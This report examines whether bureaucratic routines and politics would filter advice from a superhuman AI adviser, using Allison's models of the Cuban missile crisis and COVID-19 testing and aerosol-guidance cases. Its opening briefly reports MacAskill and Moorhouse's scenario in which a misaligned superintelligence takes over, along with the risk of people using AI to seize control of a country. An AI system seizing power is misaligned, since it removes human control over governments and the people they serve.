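# How bureaucratic politics and organizational routines would filter advice from superhuman AI

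## Why good advice might not be enough

A president or a cabinet can choose a policy, but the staff of ministries, armed services and agencies have to turn it into budgets, orders and daily work, and legislators often have to approve the money. Since the 1960s, political scientists have studied how far the results can differ from what leaders wanted. This research has a new use now that some researchers expect AI systems to become better advisers than any human, and expect governments to consult them.

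A superhuman adviser is an AI system whose recommendations are better than those of any human expert or staff. We also assume that it is aligned and honest, meaning that it pursues the aims its users intend and hides nothing from them. If such advisers are coming, working out today how to handle new weapons or engineered diseases can seem pointless, since a government could wait and ask them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, state this argument in order to dispute it. (MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher who now works on the consequences of advanced AI.) It runs as follows. Most of the hard problems will arise only after superintelligence, an AI far smarter than humans, exists. If the superintelligence is badly misaligned, it takes over and no other preparation matters. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their remaining problems. Either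 way, alignment is the only thing worth working on now. Where the people using the superintelligence are a government, the hopeful half of the argument rests on three premises:

1. The adviser would give the right recommendations.
2. Leaders would ask for the recommendations and accept them.
3. Governments would carry the recommendations out in time.

People dispute the first two premises because developers may fail to align their systems, and leaders may distrust a machine or dislike what it tells them. The rest of this report assumes that both premises hold and examines the third, that governments would carry out good advice in time. Progress in AI research does least to settle this one, because it depends on what human organizations do after a leader has approved the advice.

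### The case for trusted AI advisers

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of life with superhuman AI, made an optimistic case for AI advice in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. He started by observing that politicians, bureaucrats, journalists and voters do mental work, where AI adds most. He then described several ways in which trusted AI advisers would change how a government behaves.

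Leaders often damage their own long-run interests because they do not see where a policy is heading. An AI adviser could forecast how a neglected problem will hurt a president's chances of re-election, or the standing of a ruling party that holds no elections. It could also specify the remedy, including which official to replace and which regulation to cancel. Shulman did not think the whole public would have to believe the adviser before leaders used it. Leaders can have their own allies build or audit the system, and they want results.

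Shulman argues that bureaucrats tend to minimise their chance of being blamed or fired, so a local official may play down bad news. But if everybody knows what the honest adviser recommended, an official who follows the recommendation is harder to blame when things go wrong, and a politician who rejects it looks much worse to voters after a failure. Shulman's example is the COVID-19 pandemic.

His remaining point is that a leader cannot hire enough people who are both expert and trustworthy to watch every office a decision must pass through. AI would end this shortage. Capable AI staff could follow the decision down the chain, find the office where it has stalled and tell the leader what would get it moving.

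Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised several objections with Shulman. Some social questions may be impossible to answer without experiments that nobody can run. People may distrust even a system with an excellent record. And politics is a contest for power, so an opposition party could ask its own AI advisers how to make the government fail. Shulman replied that some people already forecast events better than others, which suggests that forecasting is a skill that can be improved. He said that sabotage works mainly when voters blame the wrong side, and that advisers would help voters place the blame correctly. He thought that if even 5% of voters took such assessments seriously and changed their votes accordingly, the political effect could be enormous.

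No government has had a superhuman adviser, so these arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, and some hold up better than others when applied to the third premise. Forecasts that show leaders where their interests lie help them decide, but the second premise already assumes a decision. Public advice can protect lower officials from blame, but governments keep much of their defence and intelligence advice secret, and protection from blame doesn't give an official money or legal power. The extra staff matter most. They could find a blocked approval within hours, though the person with the legal power to refuse it could keep refusing. Whether loyal AI staff could do the ministries' work themselves is a separate question. Shulman himself expected "great inertia and resistance" to reforms of political institutions, such as holding elections more often while technology advances rapidly.

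### What can wait and what cannot

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours that leaving problems to aligned superintelligence works "in many cases, but not in all".

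Good advice might come too late. People might use AI of middling ability to seize control of a country, and a wiser system built later would then answer to them. Some opportunities to influence policy also close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on outer space by around 2027, when the last significant one will have stood nearly unchanged for sixty years. They also suggest that while neither the United States nor China knows which of them will win, the two could promise to share future power, because each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of it to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that promise.

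Other exceptions come closer to the third premise. New treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and the two authors think superintelligence might not shorten this by much. Officials need time to learn enough to judge what an adviser tells them. Political terms last years, so whoever holds office when the advice arrives will probably still be in office after the chance to act has passed.

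These delays stem from uneven acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, but that human thinking and institutional schedules would not speed up to match. For the people in charge, they suggest, it would be as if the past hundred years had brought the same inventions while everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine history compressed by a factor of ten, so that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been different and much riskier.

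Governments may also be slow to start using AI advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Procurement rules and data privacy concerns can keep such tools out of an office when a decision is due. MacAskill said in his interview that companies might switch quite quickly from human to AI management, but that by default he expected government to be much slower. Wiblin asked whether Congress could sit around the clock in an emergency. MacAskill found the idea interesting but doubted it would come close to what was needed, and Wiblin added that Congress would probably agree to it too late.

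Decision-makers may follow only the recommendations that appeal to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology.

Their remedies are for agencies to revise or waive the rules that keep AI tools out, sign confidentiality agreements with developers and start training staff. These steps seem sensible, and nearly all of them serve to get good advice to the person who decides. A government that took all of them would have a leader who has a correct recommendation and sincerely wants to follow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say less about what happens next. They warn that society may fail to take important new ideas seriously because of "institutional inertia" and vested interests in outdated methods. "Inertia" is an imprecise description of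 organizations that are busy all day with other things, and political science has a more exact one.

### Three models of how a government acts

Harvard political scientist Graham Allison compared three ways of explaining what governments do. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) applied each of them to the American naval blockade of Cuba after the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles there. Allison wrote about foreign policy, but he noted that analysts use similar models in other fields of government. In a shorter journal version, Allison (1969) specified that the models deal with both national decisions and their implementation, which makes them useful for tracing what happens to a recommendation after a leader accepts it.

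Model I treats the state as one rational actor. The state has goals, sees several alternatives, estimates the consequences of each and picks the one whose consequences rank highest. An analyst using this model explains an action by finding the goal that made it a reasonable choice. Allison compares the analyst to someone who sees only chess moves on a screen and assumes that one player is making them to win. He thought that most analysts and most newspaper readers reason this way without noticing.

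Model II, the organizational process model, treats government action as the output of large organizations following their routines. Leaders oversee a loose alliance of departments, each with its own narrow set of problems and fixed ways of working. They can choose among what these departments already know how to do, and can sometimes disturb their behavior, but cannot control it in detail. Allison concluded that there is a considerable gap between what leaders choose and what organizations implement. He expected projects to fail more often when they need precise coordination among several organizations, or when they require a unit to do something far from its usual duties.

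Model III, the governmental politics model, which Allison at first called bureaucratic politics, is about the people at the top of those organizations. A secretary of state, a defence secretary and a general share power but differ in what they see and what they stand to lose, so they bargain, and the result is often something none of them intended. In the chess analogy, several players argue over each move, and one may give up a knight to gain a better position for his own rook. Allison remarked that people with government experience take it for granted that deciding what is right is easier than getting the government to do it.

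The optimistic case is strongest if Model I is true. A superhuman adviser would show the rational actor better alternatives and more accurate consequences, and better action would follow because choosing and doing are one step in this model. Shulman's view is more complicated. He describes local officials who fear for their careers, which fits Model III, and AI staff whose job is to find where decisions have gone astray. But he expects trusted advisers to push officials toward the behaviour that Model I describes. Whether advisers could do so depends on how hard the routines and bargains are to change.

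Allison's evidence does not settle that. He described his accounts of the blockade as mainly a way to generate hypotheses, and left testing for later. In 1999, Allison and Philip Zelikow published a revised edition of *Essence of Decision*, the book that grew out of the paper. Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems. The models are better used as sets of questions to ask about cases where the record shows what an organization did with good advice.

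### Owners, and the fates of a recommendation

Allison's account of the missile crisis includes a small example of what can go wrong. On 4 October 1962 an American committee decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October. In between, the State Department pressed for less risky options, such as drones, and the Air Force and the CIA argued over who should fly. The CIA had the better-equipped planes, while the Defense Department preferred a pilot in uniform, and in the end Air Force pilots flew CIA aircraft. Allison writes that for the organizations involved, the issue was "Whose job was it to be?" He withheld the details of those ten days from the journal version, so the example calls for some caution.

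An owner is an organization with the authority to carry out a recommendation, the money and staff to do it, and the credit or blame for the result. Two organizations were eager to own the spy flight, but many useful tasks have no owner.

In an invented case, a country's superhuman AI adviser recommends that the government test city wastewater for new pathogens. Technicians would take samples at sewage works every week, read the genetic material in them and report any organism they did not recognise, perhaps before the first patients reached a hospital. The recommendation is correct, and the prime minister accepts it the same day.

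Monitoring sewage for disease falls between three ministries, each with only part of what the job requires. The health ministry investigates outbreaks and runs laboratories, but its officials have no right to enter a sewage works. The environment ministry's inspectors already visit sewage works and test samples for chemicals, but they know little about disease and would get no credit for detecting it. The defence ministry has money and equipment for detecting biological weapons, but its lawyers doubt that city sewers are the armed forces' business.

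One of three things can then happen. The recommendation is absorbed if officials carry it out in substance. If they do, then a year or two later there should be a budget line, a named office, samples arriving every week, and results going to someone with the power to act on them.

A recommendation is distorted if officials carry it out or cite it to serve another purpose. The defence ministry might quote the adviser's report in a request for new laboratories and then take samples only at its own bases. The health ministry might quote it to win money for hospital equipment. An outsider can detect this by comparing the ministry's new request with its requests from before the advice. If the items are the same and only the justification has changed, the ministry has used the recommendation to argue for something it already wanted.

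Advice is ignored if nobody ever acts on it. For example, nobody budgets for it, and no technician visits a sewage works. The government may still respond with a speech by the prime minister, a working group, and letters in which each ministry invites another to take the lead.

These signs can mislead. A ministry that had planned to test wastewater anyway will look as if it had absorbed the advice, so an observer needs to know what was already under way. Delay is harder to judge. If a programme opens four years after the recommendation, the advice counts as absorbed if the next new pathogen arrives in the fifth year, but if the pathogen arrives in the third, the programme opens too late to help.

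## Standard operating procedures and what they do to a recommendation

Officials can delay or shrink a good recommendation without opposing it, by handling it the way they handle everything else. A routine is a repeated pattern of action in an organization. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a fixed rule for a recurring type of case, such as the steps a laboratory follows for each blood sample. Both are central to Allison's Model II, the organizational process model.

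### The steps of Model II

A government divides its problems among departments and agencies. The United States gives diplomacy to the State Department, military defence to the Defense Department and intelligence to the CIA. Allison points out that a department needs some power of its own to do its share, so it also decides much of what to notice and how to respond. This division gives each part of a problem closer attention than a president could, but few important problems fit inside one department.

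Each organization then looks after its own part. In Allison's view, organizations are guided less by broad goals than by a list of troubles to avoid, such as losing money, staff or territory to a rival. Kennedy's first budget raised Air Force spending by about 4% but cut the service's share of all military spending. The Air Force protested, which puzzled many civilians in the Defense Department.

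Hundreds of people can act together only if they follow SOPs. Allison compares this to American football, where eleven players cannot each do what seems best at the moment, so the quarterback calls a play they have all practised. He uses "program" for a rehearsed set of SOPs that produces a complex action, such as building a base. An organization has a limited number of programs, and its staff can do little to change one while carrying it out.

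If no SOP fits the case, staff search for an answer. Allison's description of this search draws heavily on *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March's study of how businesses decide. People start searching when something goes wrong. They look first near the symptom and then near what they already do, and they stop at an answer that is good enough. A superhuman adviser would search much more widely, so its best answer may be far from anything the staff would have considered. It may also arrive before anything has gone wrong, when nobody in the organization sees a need to search.

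These routines leave the leader with a short list of options. In 1914, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia could mobilise his whole army or none of it, because the army had no program for mobilising in part. Even the option a leader picks may not be carried out. After a war warning on 27 November 1941, General Douglas MacArthur ordered the heavy bombers in the Philippines to a safer airfield. The Army had not completed the move when Japan attacked, even though the defenders had nine hours' warning. Allison, drawing on Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, explains that the Army had kept doing what it knew how to do, which was to reinforce the island.

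### The Cuban evidence, before and after 1999

Allison first tested these ideas on the missile crisis using newspapers, memoirs and published testimony. Much better records appeared later, including transcripts of Kennedy's secretly taped meetings and material from Soviet files. Allison and Zelikow (1999) used them to rewrite the case in *Essence of Decision* and acknowledged that the new evidence proved several of the original explanations wrong.

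The evidence on the Soviet side became stronger. Allison had already described how Colonel Wright, an American intelligence officer, noticed in photographs that Soviet anti-aircraft sites in western Cuba formed a trapezoid, a pattern he knew from sites that guarded long-range missiles inside the Soviet Union. His observation helped persuade analysts to send a spy plane over the area.

Allison and Zelikow found the same habits at the ballistic missile sites. Crews built four launchers at each medium-range site because such sites always had four. They set intermediate-range launchers 750 feet apart because that was the standard distance. They also brought a spare missile for each pair of launchers, as they did at home, although the Americans would almost certainly have destroyed the launchers before anyone could reload.

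The Soviet crews in Cuba had no routine for camouflage because they had never hidden construction work at home, and they had orders to be ready by early November. They put up netting and painted covers only after Kennedy announced on 22 October that the United States had discovered the missiles. Kennedy told the head of the CIA that without the early pictures, they might have missed the missiles.

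A leader's purpose could also get lost before it reached the people meant to serve it. Khrushchev worried that American U-2 spy planes would find the missiles, so he had anti-aircraft weapons sent to Cuba first. But the crews' orders apparently let them fire only if attacked, and one Soviet general recalled that they could not even track the planes by radar. Allison and Zelikow infer that whoever wrote the orders had not heard Khrushchev explain his worry. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that the crews were unsure what they had seen and did nothing.

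The new records complicated the account of the proposed American air strike. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force offered as many as 500 sorties (flights by single aircraft) against missile sites, airfields and other targets. In his early account, Allison traced the size of this plan to old contingency plans for attacking Castro. He wrote that the planners had ruled out a smaller strike without studying it, because they classed the missiles as "mobile". Civilian experts later found that moving one took six days. Allison also rejected as false the Air Force's statement that a surgical strike could not promise more than 90% success.

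Allison and Zelikow agree that the planners started from an existing plan, Oplan 312. But Kennedy had asked for a study of strike options in August, and Air Force staff had spent weeks revising the plan and practising on a model of Cuban aircraft shelters in Nevada. The 90% figure came from statistics on bombing accuracy, and beyond that point each extra aircraft added very little. The Air Force did inflate the numbers, though, because it firmly believed that it should not send pilots against any target before destroying the air defences around it. That meant attacking scores of anti-aircraft sites, and during the week the sortie count for this larger strike grew from 194 to between 350 and 500.

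The civilians choosing between the options barely understood how planners had produced these figures. A superhuman adviser could have told them at once which assumption made the strike so large. By 25 October, after low-level flights had produced better photographs and civilians had reviewed the assumptions, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reported a fair chance of destroying the missiles with very few aircraft.

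The largest change concerns the naval blockade, which Kennedy's advisers chose partly by bargaining and the Navy then had to run. Early histories reported that Kennedy had ordered the Navy to move its line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison calculated from the place where a destroyer boarded the freighter *Marucla* that the Navy's ships were still about 500 miles out, and he concluded that the Navy had not moved the line. In the 1999 account, Kennedy overruled McNamara and drew the line in from 800 miles to 500, so the destroyers were probably where he wanted them.

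That order mattered because the *Kimovsk*, a Soviet ship carrying missiles, had passed the 800-mile line during the night. Under the original plan, the Navy would probably have tried to stop it soon after dawn on 24 October. Kennedy's plan scheduled the interception for several hours later, and by then the ship had turned back.

The later account also gives rivalry a smaller part in the delay of the U-2 flight that found the missiles. Officials argued until 9 October, but bad weather then held up the flight until the 14th.

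The corrected case supports a narrower version of Model II. Routines shaped what soldiers built and which options leaders saw, but contrary to what Allison had thought, the Navy did not defy a direct order. Kennedy could change the blockade because he asked about it ship by ship and hour by hour, which no president can do for every policy. Loyal AI staff of the kind Shulman describes could give that attention to many more decisions.

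### The wastewater advice in the health ministry

In the invented wastewater case, the prime minister sends the adviser's recommendation to the health ministry and orders officials to carry it out. To spend money on it, the ministry has to file a budget request, and the form has boxes for the name of the disease, the number of patients and the cost per test. The adviser recommended looking for organisms that nobody has identified yet, but the official has to fill in the boxes, so she lists six known diseases.

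Next, the ministry must decide which unit receives the request. Its outbreak division starts work when doctors report patients, and there are no patients. The request mentions samples, so it goes to the laboratory division. The laboratories have a separate test for each known disease, but no staff to read all the genetic material in a sample, so they drop that part of the request. Health officials have no right to enter a sewage works, but the laboratories' couriers already visit hospitals, so the laboratories will sample hospital drains instead. They will publish the results in their monthly bulletin.

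No official has opposed the recommendation, and each change is sensible on its own. A year later the ministry has a budget line, a named office and regular samples, but the programme tests for six familiar diseases in places where people are already ill. The adviser wanted warning of an unfamiliar disease before anyone reached a hospital. The prime minister could easily believe that the ministry has adopted the advice, although the ministry has distorted it to suit its usual purpose.

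In March 1940 General George Marshall, the head of the United States Army, asked for a new branch in G-2, the Army's intelligence staff, to evaluate information. G-2 did expand, but Allison reports that the extra people went mainly into the espionage work it was already doing, and that at the end of 1941 G-2 was still occupied almost entirely with subversion.

### How rules harden on the way down

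A recommendation also changes as it moves down through the layers of a single organization. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, describes how flexible rules become rigid on the way down. Pahlka's example is a federal information security law that offers government software teams a menu of about 300 security measures, from which they should pick the ones that suit their system. In practice, Pahlka writes, agencies routinely make teams carry out all 300. This can add months or even years, and it takes time away from testing, so the software ends up less secure.

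This happens because officials at several levels have to approve a launch, and most of them lack the expertise to judge which security measures matter. If hackers break in later, anybody who approved a shorter list will have to explain why. Each official is therefore safer demanding every measure, even though this is bad for the agency.

Pahlka tells a similar story about hiring. In 2017 a Pentagon software team held a contest to find security flaws, and Jack Cable beat about 600 other researchers. The team encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer compared his list of programming tools with the official job description, saw no connection and rejected him. The department later advised him to sell computers in a shop for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

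Pahlka, who supplies these examples, wants government to have more technical staff and fewer controls, and the examples don't show how often such things happen. Pahlka also reports a successful pilot at two federal agencies, in which experts in the field judged job candidates and managers were happier with the people they hired.

In the cases she describes, a superhuman adviser could explain to a personnel officer what Cable's programming tools were, or tell an approving official which 40 security measures mattered. This would remove the officials' ignorance but not necessarily their fear of blame. The approving official would still want to know whether an inspector would accept "the AI recommended it" as an excuse, and the government would need a rule to settle that.

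### How rigid are routines?

Some scholars think Allison made organizations look too stupid. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object that Model II treats simple rules as if they must produce simple, predictable behaviour. They illustrate the point with a formula in which each decision depends only on the one before:

next value = 3.7 × current value × (1 − current value)

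Simple rules can produce complicated behavior. If you start with 0.4 and repeatedly replace x with 3.7x(1 − x), you get 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the sequence never settles down. Chess has only a handful of rules for moving the pieces, but they allow a practically endless number of games. A large agency has far more procedures than chess has pieces, and it can combine them. Some of its rules will also conflict, so even someone who knows them all may be unable to predict which one an official will apply.

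Bendor and Hammond are making a logical argument, and they say they are not claiming that any particular agency works this way. Complicated behaviour is also not necessarily intelligent. A ministry whose budget jumped about erratically would be no better at carrying out advice than one whose budget never changed.

Their argument that organizations can outperform their members is more useful here. An organization can have many specialists work on different parts of a problem at the same time. It can also assign several teams the same task, as the US Navy did when it developed the Polaris missile. If each of *n* teams works independently and has probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With three teams and even odds for each, that chance is about 88%. An organization also acquires new habits of thought when it hires people from a new profession, as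 the Army Corps of Engineers did when environmental analysts began to question its water projects.

Bendor and Hammond suspect that Allison judged routines more harshly than Herbert Simon did because Allison compared organizations with a perfectly rational person. Simon, whose work on decision-making Allison used, compared them with ordinary people, who can attend to only a little at a time. By that standard, routines help a great deal. The missile crisis supports Simon too. The Americans found the missiles partly because clerks had a system for comparing refugees' reports and photo interpreters could get through some 28,000 feet of film in about a day.

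A superhuman adviser would make Allison's demanding standard relevant again, but only for thinking. People would still have to collect sewage samples, drive them to a laboratory and repeat this every week, and routines remain a ministry's best tool for that work.

Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland raised a different objection in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003), arguing that people change routines as they perform them, because no two performances are quite alike. The Soviet troops in Cuba partly fit this description. Allison and Zelikow write that the units soon had to alter or ignore some of their original instructions. But those changes came from difficulties the crews met on the ground, while the camouflage improved only after the Americans had found the missiles. Small adjustments by staff could improve an existing wastewater programme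 but seem less likely to create one.

### Advice written as a routine

The adviser could try to avoid all this by sending the ministry a finished routine instead of a few pages of advice: a completed budget form, a legal basis for entering sewage works, training notes, a schedule and a laboratory protocol. The health official would no longer have to invent six diseases for her form. Organizations usually build new activities out of old ones, and the adviser could do this deliberately. The environment ministry's inspectors already fill bottles at sewage works to test for chemicals, so the adviser would ask them to fill one more. An adviser that knew every rule in the government could find the combination of existing powers that made this legal.

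Leaders can introduce a new procedure this way quickly. During the blockade, McNamara had the Navy prepare a signal for telling Soviet submarines to surface, using depth charges too small to damage them, and it was ready in about a day. But on the morning of 24 October, Kennedy was alarmed to learn that his ships might be about to use it. Neither he nor, apparently, anyone else in the room knew that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

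A ready-made routine is only as good as the information behind it, and agencies often lack an accurate description of their own work. Pahlka worked with California's unemployment department in 2020, when it had about 5,000 employees. A handful of them understood individual parts of its computer systems, and nobody understood how the parts worked together. A superhuman adviser might work out how the systems function from the code and records faster than any person could, if the department let it see them.

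Even a perfect description would leave a harder obstacle. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described routines as a truce between people who want different things. A routine fixes who does what and how much anyone can demand of them, and while it lasts they stop fighting about it. Allison made a related point about agencies, which keep the peace with one another through agreed budget shares and accepted areas of responsibility, although the underlying conflict never quite goes away.

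The extra bottle would disturb several such agreements. The inspectors may have agreed to a fixed number of visits a day, and filling another bottle at every stop would leave time for fewer. The companies that run the sewage works may cooperate because inspectors test only for chemicals, and a finding of disease could bring them bad publicity. The environment ministry would pay for the collection while the health ministry took the credit for any discovery. All of these people could accept the adviser's science, and agree that the routine was the best available for the country, and still object because they thought it would leave them worse off.

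The adviser could draft its recommendation to avoid some of these problems, for example by proposing to pay for extra inspectors out of the health budget. Each concession would make the routine easier to accept, and a good adviser might know which ones to offer. But it would then be negotiating, and could offer only what the prime minister was willing to give up.

The most important detail would be the hardest to assign to anyone. If a laboratory finds an organism it cannot identify, somebody has to decide the same day whether to warn hospitals. No existing job includes that duty, and whoever took it on would risk being blamed for a false alarm. The environment ministry might agree to the extra bottle within a month, but the two ministries could disagree for years about who should receive the laboratory's call.

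## Outside expertise and agency routines in early COVID-19

In early 2020, some people outside the responsible agencies already had good answers to urgent questions about COVID-19. American state and university laboratories knew how to build a test for the virus, and physicists and engineers knew how long small particles stay in the air. The American government took most of February to let those laboratories test patients. The World Health Organization (WHO) took more than a year to tell the public clearly that people catch the virus by inhaling small particles. Each delay had several causes, and better advice would have removed only some of them.

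### The CDC's test

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, usually makes the country's first test for a new disease, partly because it is often the first American organization to obtain samples. After Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020, the CDC designed its own test instead of adopting WHO's. The fullest official account of what followed is *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC. The office's auditors attribute the CDC's choice to design its own test partly to timing, since WHO was developing its test at the same time, and partly to American rules on approving tests. They did not assess whether the choice was scientifically sound.

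The job went to a research laboratory that studied respiratory viruses other than influenza. It had two or three scientists and no procedures for manufacturing test kits. On 15 January its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and eventually got about 13, some of them part-time. Some CDC employees told the auditors that other parts of the agency had held back staff because they wanted to "keep their own teams together".

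A laboratory needs genetic material from the virus to check a new test. Outside manufacturers could not supply any for at least two weeks, so the research laboratory pressed the CDC laboratory that was already making the test's chemicals to make the viral material too. That laboratory normally kept the two kinds of work apart, because a trace of viral material in the chemicals can cause a false positive. It gave in, and tried to limit the risk by using separate machines in separate rooms. CDC scientists later concluded that contamination during manufacturing had caused false positives, and that a design flaw might also have caused them.

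The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the kit for emergency use on 4 February, a day after receiving the complete application. Within days, the CDC made the kit available to 115 laboratories without finishing its quality checks. According to G2 Intelligence's *CDC Knowingly Shipped Flawed COVID-19 Test Kits to Public Labs*, the US broadcaster NPR later reported that a CDC scientist had found a high failure rate on 6 February. By 12 February, 26 public health laboratories had reported problems with N3, one of the kit's four components.

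Missing routines did more damage in this laboratory than the obstructive routines that Model II would lead an analyst to look for. Staff had to invent the manufacturing process as they went along, and they used about four different versions of the quality checks. An existing rule might have prevented the contamination, but people set it aside because they were in a hurry.

### The laboratories that had to wait

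Emergency authorization is supposed to speed things up, because a developer only has to show that it is reasonable to believe a test may work, a lower standard than usual. But in this emergency the FDA also required authorization for tests that hospitals and public laboratories had built for their own use, which it normally left alone. Until 29 February, the CDC's test was the only one authorized in the country.

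The FDA was slow to notice how few public laboratories were testing. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) explains that the FDA dealt with test developers, not with the laboratories that used the tests. The FDA assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing, and began to doubt this only after seeing press reports. On 21 February the CDC told the FDA that the number was seven, and assured it that these laboratories and the CDC's own were meeting the country's needs.

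Three days later the Association of Public Health Laboratories wrote to the head of the FDA, asking it to let some member laboratories use their own tests. Many laboratories had not known they could apply for authorization. On 26 February the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out N3, after CDC data confirmed that the results would be just as good. The CDC had distributed a working replacement kit by 28 February, and on the 29th the FDA let qualified laboratories start using tests they had developed and checked themselves, provided they applied for authorization within 15 business days.

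Helen Chu, an infectious disease doctor in Seattle, and her team were collecting nasal swabs for an influenza study and wanted to test them for the new virus. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that CDC officials had referred the team to the FDA. The FDA could not approve the tests because Chu's research laboratory lacked a clinical certificate, which a different agency issues. On 25 February the team tested the swabs anyway and found the virus in a local teenager who had not travelled recently, a sign that it was already spreading in the area. Regulators then told the team to stop. The rules the team had broken protect patients from unreliable laboratories, and the volunteers had agreed only to research on influenza. Each office could defend its position, although the country badly needed the results.

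Few laboratories used the new FDA policy at first. Seven did in the first week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. Manufacturers making the CDC's design under contract supplied more tests, releasing more than a million in the first week of March.

### South Korea

South Korea also authorised its first COVID-19 test on 4 February, but a private company had made it. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed its rules so that officials could quickly approve new tests in an emergency. On 27 January 2020 health officials met about 20 companies, asked them to make tests and promised fast approval. Reuters reported that by the middle of March South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while the United States, with over six times the population, had tested about 60,000.

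South Korea had other advantages, including firms that were ready to produce the tests and officials who remembered the 2015 outbreak, so the comparison can't show how much the rules alone contributed. But the rules spared officials from writing a new policy while the virus was spreading. American officials relied on a sequence that had worked in earlier outbreaks, in which the CDC made the first test and companies followed. When Ebola and Zika broke out, the CDC already had decades of experience testing for them.

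### Droplets and aerosols

Before 2020, infection-control guidance usually divided exhaled particles into droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and smaller aerosols, which float. The usual dividing line was a diameter of about five micrometres (0.005 mm). Under this guidance, hospital staff needed only a surgical mask for a disease that spread by droplets, but for an airborne disease they needed a respirator, which seals against the face and filters the air.

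The physics does not support that line. In still air a small particle falls at a speed of roughly

v = ρgd² / 18μ

where ρ is the particle's density, g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the diameter and μ is the viscosity of air. For a watery particle of five micrometres this gives about 0.76 millimetres per second, so it needs 33 minutes to fall 1.5 metres. Doubling the diameter makes it fall four times as fast, but a ten-micrometre particle, which counted as a droplet, would still take about eight minutes. Ordinary air currents could carry it across a hospital ward in that time.

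On 28 March 2020 WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". The aerosol physicist Lidia Morawska and other scientists took their objections to WHO in early April. In July she and Donald Milton published an open letter, supported by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread and recommend better ventilation. WHO replied within days that it could not rule out such spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. In September the CDC posted a page that described airborne particles as a main route of spread, then removed it, saying staff had posted a draft by mistake. WHO's public advice did not clearly describe infection by inhaled aerosols until the end of April 2021, and the CDC gave inhalation similar prominence a week later.

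In Britain, officials carried over the old distinction when they adapted their first COVID-19 guidance for hospitals from guidance on pandemic influenza. The cover of the Department of Health and Social Care's *COVID-19* (2024) shows this adaptation. Witnesses later argued about it before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry led by Heather Hallett, a former judge. *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission* (Beggs, 2024), written for the inquiry, described the misconceptions about airborne spread that had affected policy. Barry Jones, of the campaign group Covid-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance, told a hearing (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024) that the officials who wrote the guidance had ignored advice about aerosols that the government's own scientists gave on 14 April 2020.

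The UK Health Security Agency, which took over much of this work, defended the decision in a closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). It argued that the best early evidence, including WHO's, pointed to droplets. Britain did not have to follow WHO, but WHO's view was relevant because a virus spreads the same way in every country.

Hallett agreed with the critics, concluding in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) that the initial guidance was flawed because it assumed spread by contact and failed to consider how far the virus also spread by aerosols. She recommended that the body writing such guidance include experts on how viruses spread, explain the reasons for its precautions, and guard against every plausible route until there is enough evidence to exclude it. The last change would have helped even if nobody had known who was right, because the scientists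 warning about aerosols would not have had to prove their case before hospitals took precautions.

### How British ministers used their scientists

The Inquiry's findings on central government reveal other problems with advice. Ministers said they were "following the science", but the scientists were sometimes wrong. The BBC reported that Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, admitted they had been wrong to think that restrictions short of a lockdown could be precise enough to produce a manageable wave of infections. Ministers also did not always ask for advice. The Inquiry found that the government had devised Eat Out to Help Out, an August 2020 scheme to support restaurants, without any scientific advice, the BBC reported.

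Even when ministers had received advice, they could not always use it. In its response to the Inquiry, the UK government listed a failure "to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent, methodical way" among those of the period. This comes closest to the problem a superhuman adviser would face. The Inquiry's recommendations deal partly with who gives the advice. One, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), is to broaden the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, the main expert committee, through open recruitment.

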